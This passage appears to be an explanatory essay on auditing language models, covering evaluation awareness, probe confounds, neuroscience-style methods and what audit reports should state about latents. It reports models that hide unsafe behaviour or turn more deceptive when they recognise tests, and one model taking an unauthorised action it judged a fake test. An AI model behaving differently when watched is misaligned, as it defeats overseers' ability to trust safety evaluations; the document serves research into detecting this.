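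The readouts revealed mismatches between what the model wrote and what its activations appeared to contain. Anthropic judged that none indicated significant misalignment. The investigators worked mostly with transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged in an early version of the model, so the results don't show how common the mismatches are in the released model.

### When the model recognises a test

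*Evaluation awareness* means that a model treats its input as a test. OpenAI lists it in the GPT-6 Astra system card among the limits on what its alignment tests can show. Forkast, a news site, reports that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested.

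A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In Anthropic's study of natural language autoencoders, the readouts contained signs that the model recognised the test, even on test transcripts where it hardly ever mentioned being tested. The same signs appeared in fewer than 1% of real conversations.

When a model recognises a test, the experiment affects what it measures, as it does when a neuron adapts. But adaptation builds up over time, so physiologists can detect it with reference images and often reduce it by waiting. Neither precaution helps with a model that recognises a test, because the model can react to signs of the test in its input the first time they appear.

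In Rose and colleagues' experiments, adaptation slightly lowered responses in general, but a model that recognises a test may change exactly the behaviour the auditor is looking for. This is more like people behaving differently when they know someone is watching.

Models can behave more safely or less safely when they are being tested. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which models tended to hide unsafe behaviour in evaluations, and a study in which they were more deceptive on benchmark-style prompts than in natural conversation. Some readouts from Mythos 5.1 also suggested that the model treated a situation as a fake test and took an unauthorised action anyway.

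If a model always behaves well in tests that it recognises, those tests provide no evidence about how it behaves otherwise. Suppose it recognises a fraction *a* of *n* tests, independently of whether it would have failed them. If it fails none, the upper bound on its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test is 3/((1 − *a*)*n*). With 1,000 tests, recognising 41% of them raises the bound only from 0.3% to 0.5%, but recognising 99% raises it to 30%.

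To use this formula, the auditor needs a reliable measure of *a*. Linear probes are a common choice, but in their training and test data, purpose often varies together with format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies a probe and steering to six open models, comparing real user conversations with benchmarks for honesty and truthfulness. Benchmark questions differ from conversations in tone and layout as well as purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises this confound as an objection to evidence from probes.

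The same text can appear in a test or in real use, as when a student pastes an exam question into a real conversation or an auditor copies a real conversation into a test. A model can only use clues to tell which it is, so the auditor should vary them separately, for example by keeping the format fixed while making the scenario more or less plausible. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that "evaluation awareness" covers more than one ability, in which case a single probe may miss some of it.

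Auditors can also suppress the relevant direction and see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes doing this in scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. If misconduct increases, the model may have been behaving well because it recognised the test. But the direction may also support caution in general, as some of the rule-breaking latents in Mythos Preview seem to. Suppressing other directions by the same amount, and repeating the experiment on prompts from real use, would help distinguish these explanations. Starting tests from real sessions, as Anthropic did with the destructive actions, removes many of the clues that the model is being tested.

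### Whether neuroscience methods are worth borrowing

An auditor with full access to a model can look up a latent's filter instead of estimating it, which makes some of neuroscience's methods look second-best. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* urges researchers to exploit such advantages as ruthlessly as possible. One is that image networks reuse the same weights across the picture, so the early layers of one standard classifier have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in the human primary visual cortex. Researchers can therefore study every neuron in those layers.

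That advantage shrinks when the units are latents. A full-time reader who spent one minute on each of the 34 million latents in the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet would need more than 280 years. Access to the weights also doesn't explain what they do together. Jonas and Kording had the chip's complete wiring diagram and every transistor's state. Engineers understand the chip because they know its design, but nobody has a comparable design for a language model.

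The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives a different reason to be sceptical about borrowing: the methods have serious limits in both fields. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a network fully grows exponentially with its number of neurons. For example, 40 neurons can be switched on or off in about a trillion combinations. The essay also notes that interventions can tie a behaviour to the wrong part of a network, and that simplified descriptions can fail on new data. However, the exponential growth is a worst case, and an auditor with a narrow question doesn't need to understand the whole network.

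*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) gives an attendee's account of a keynote at Cosyne, a large neuroscience conference. The speaker, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who wrote *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, asked the audience to help researchers understand language models. Olah argued that brains and models have enough in common for the work to carry over, and that models are easier to study. The audience applauded a hostile question. The attendee accepted both arguments but thought they missed the point for people who study brains because they care about brains.

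Despite these objections, auditors still need to choose inputs well, because knowing a latent's filter doesn't tell them which texts to try or whether those texts resemble what users write. Neuroscientists often fit a deliberately simple model of a cell that is meant to hold in only one condition. An auditor could similarly ask what a latent responds to when a model reports on its own work, without explaining what the latent does in poetry. Auditors without access to the weights are in a position more like a physiologist's, so they have more reason to use physiologists' methods directly.

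### What to report about each unit

Readers of an audit can judge a claim about a unit only if they know how the auditor reached it. The table lists what an audit report should state, with made-up entries for a latent labelled "concealment".

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs used | Source and size of the sample, how the auditor wrote any additional texts, and which version of the model read them | 20 million tokens of English chat, which could easily miss triggers rarer than 1 in 7 million; 400 texts that cross concealment with words about secrecy; released version |
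| Search prior | Starting points, length limit, fluency term or generator, number of runs, and activation ratio | 40 runs, half from random tokens and half from top examples; up to 30 tokens; with and without a fluency term; best ratio 1.4 |
| Range covered | Which levels of activation and which contexts the auditor examined | Ten texts from each tenth of the range, plus 50 that fit the label but left the latent inactive; no code, no other languages |
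| Tests failed | Every test that went against the label, and the number attempted | 2 of 6: active on 61 of 100 stories about a character with a secret; setting it to zero didn't change how often the model withheld information |
| Claim made | Which sense of "encodes" the evidence supports | Responds to text about secrecy; no evidence that it detects concealment by the model or that the model uses it to conceal |

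The number attempted should include the units the auditor looked at and rejected. Suppose an auditor has ten deceptive and ten honest transcripts and searches a million latents, each with an independent 50% chance of being active on any given transcript. Each latent has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of being active on exactly the ten deceptive transcripts. The search will therefore turn up about one perfect detector by luck. The auditor should choose the latent on one set of transcripts and report its performance on another.

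An auditor who recommends a unit as an alarm should also report its false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations and the number of conversations used to measure it. If there were no false alarms in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations.
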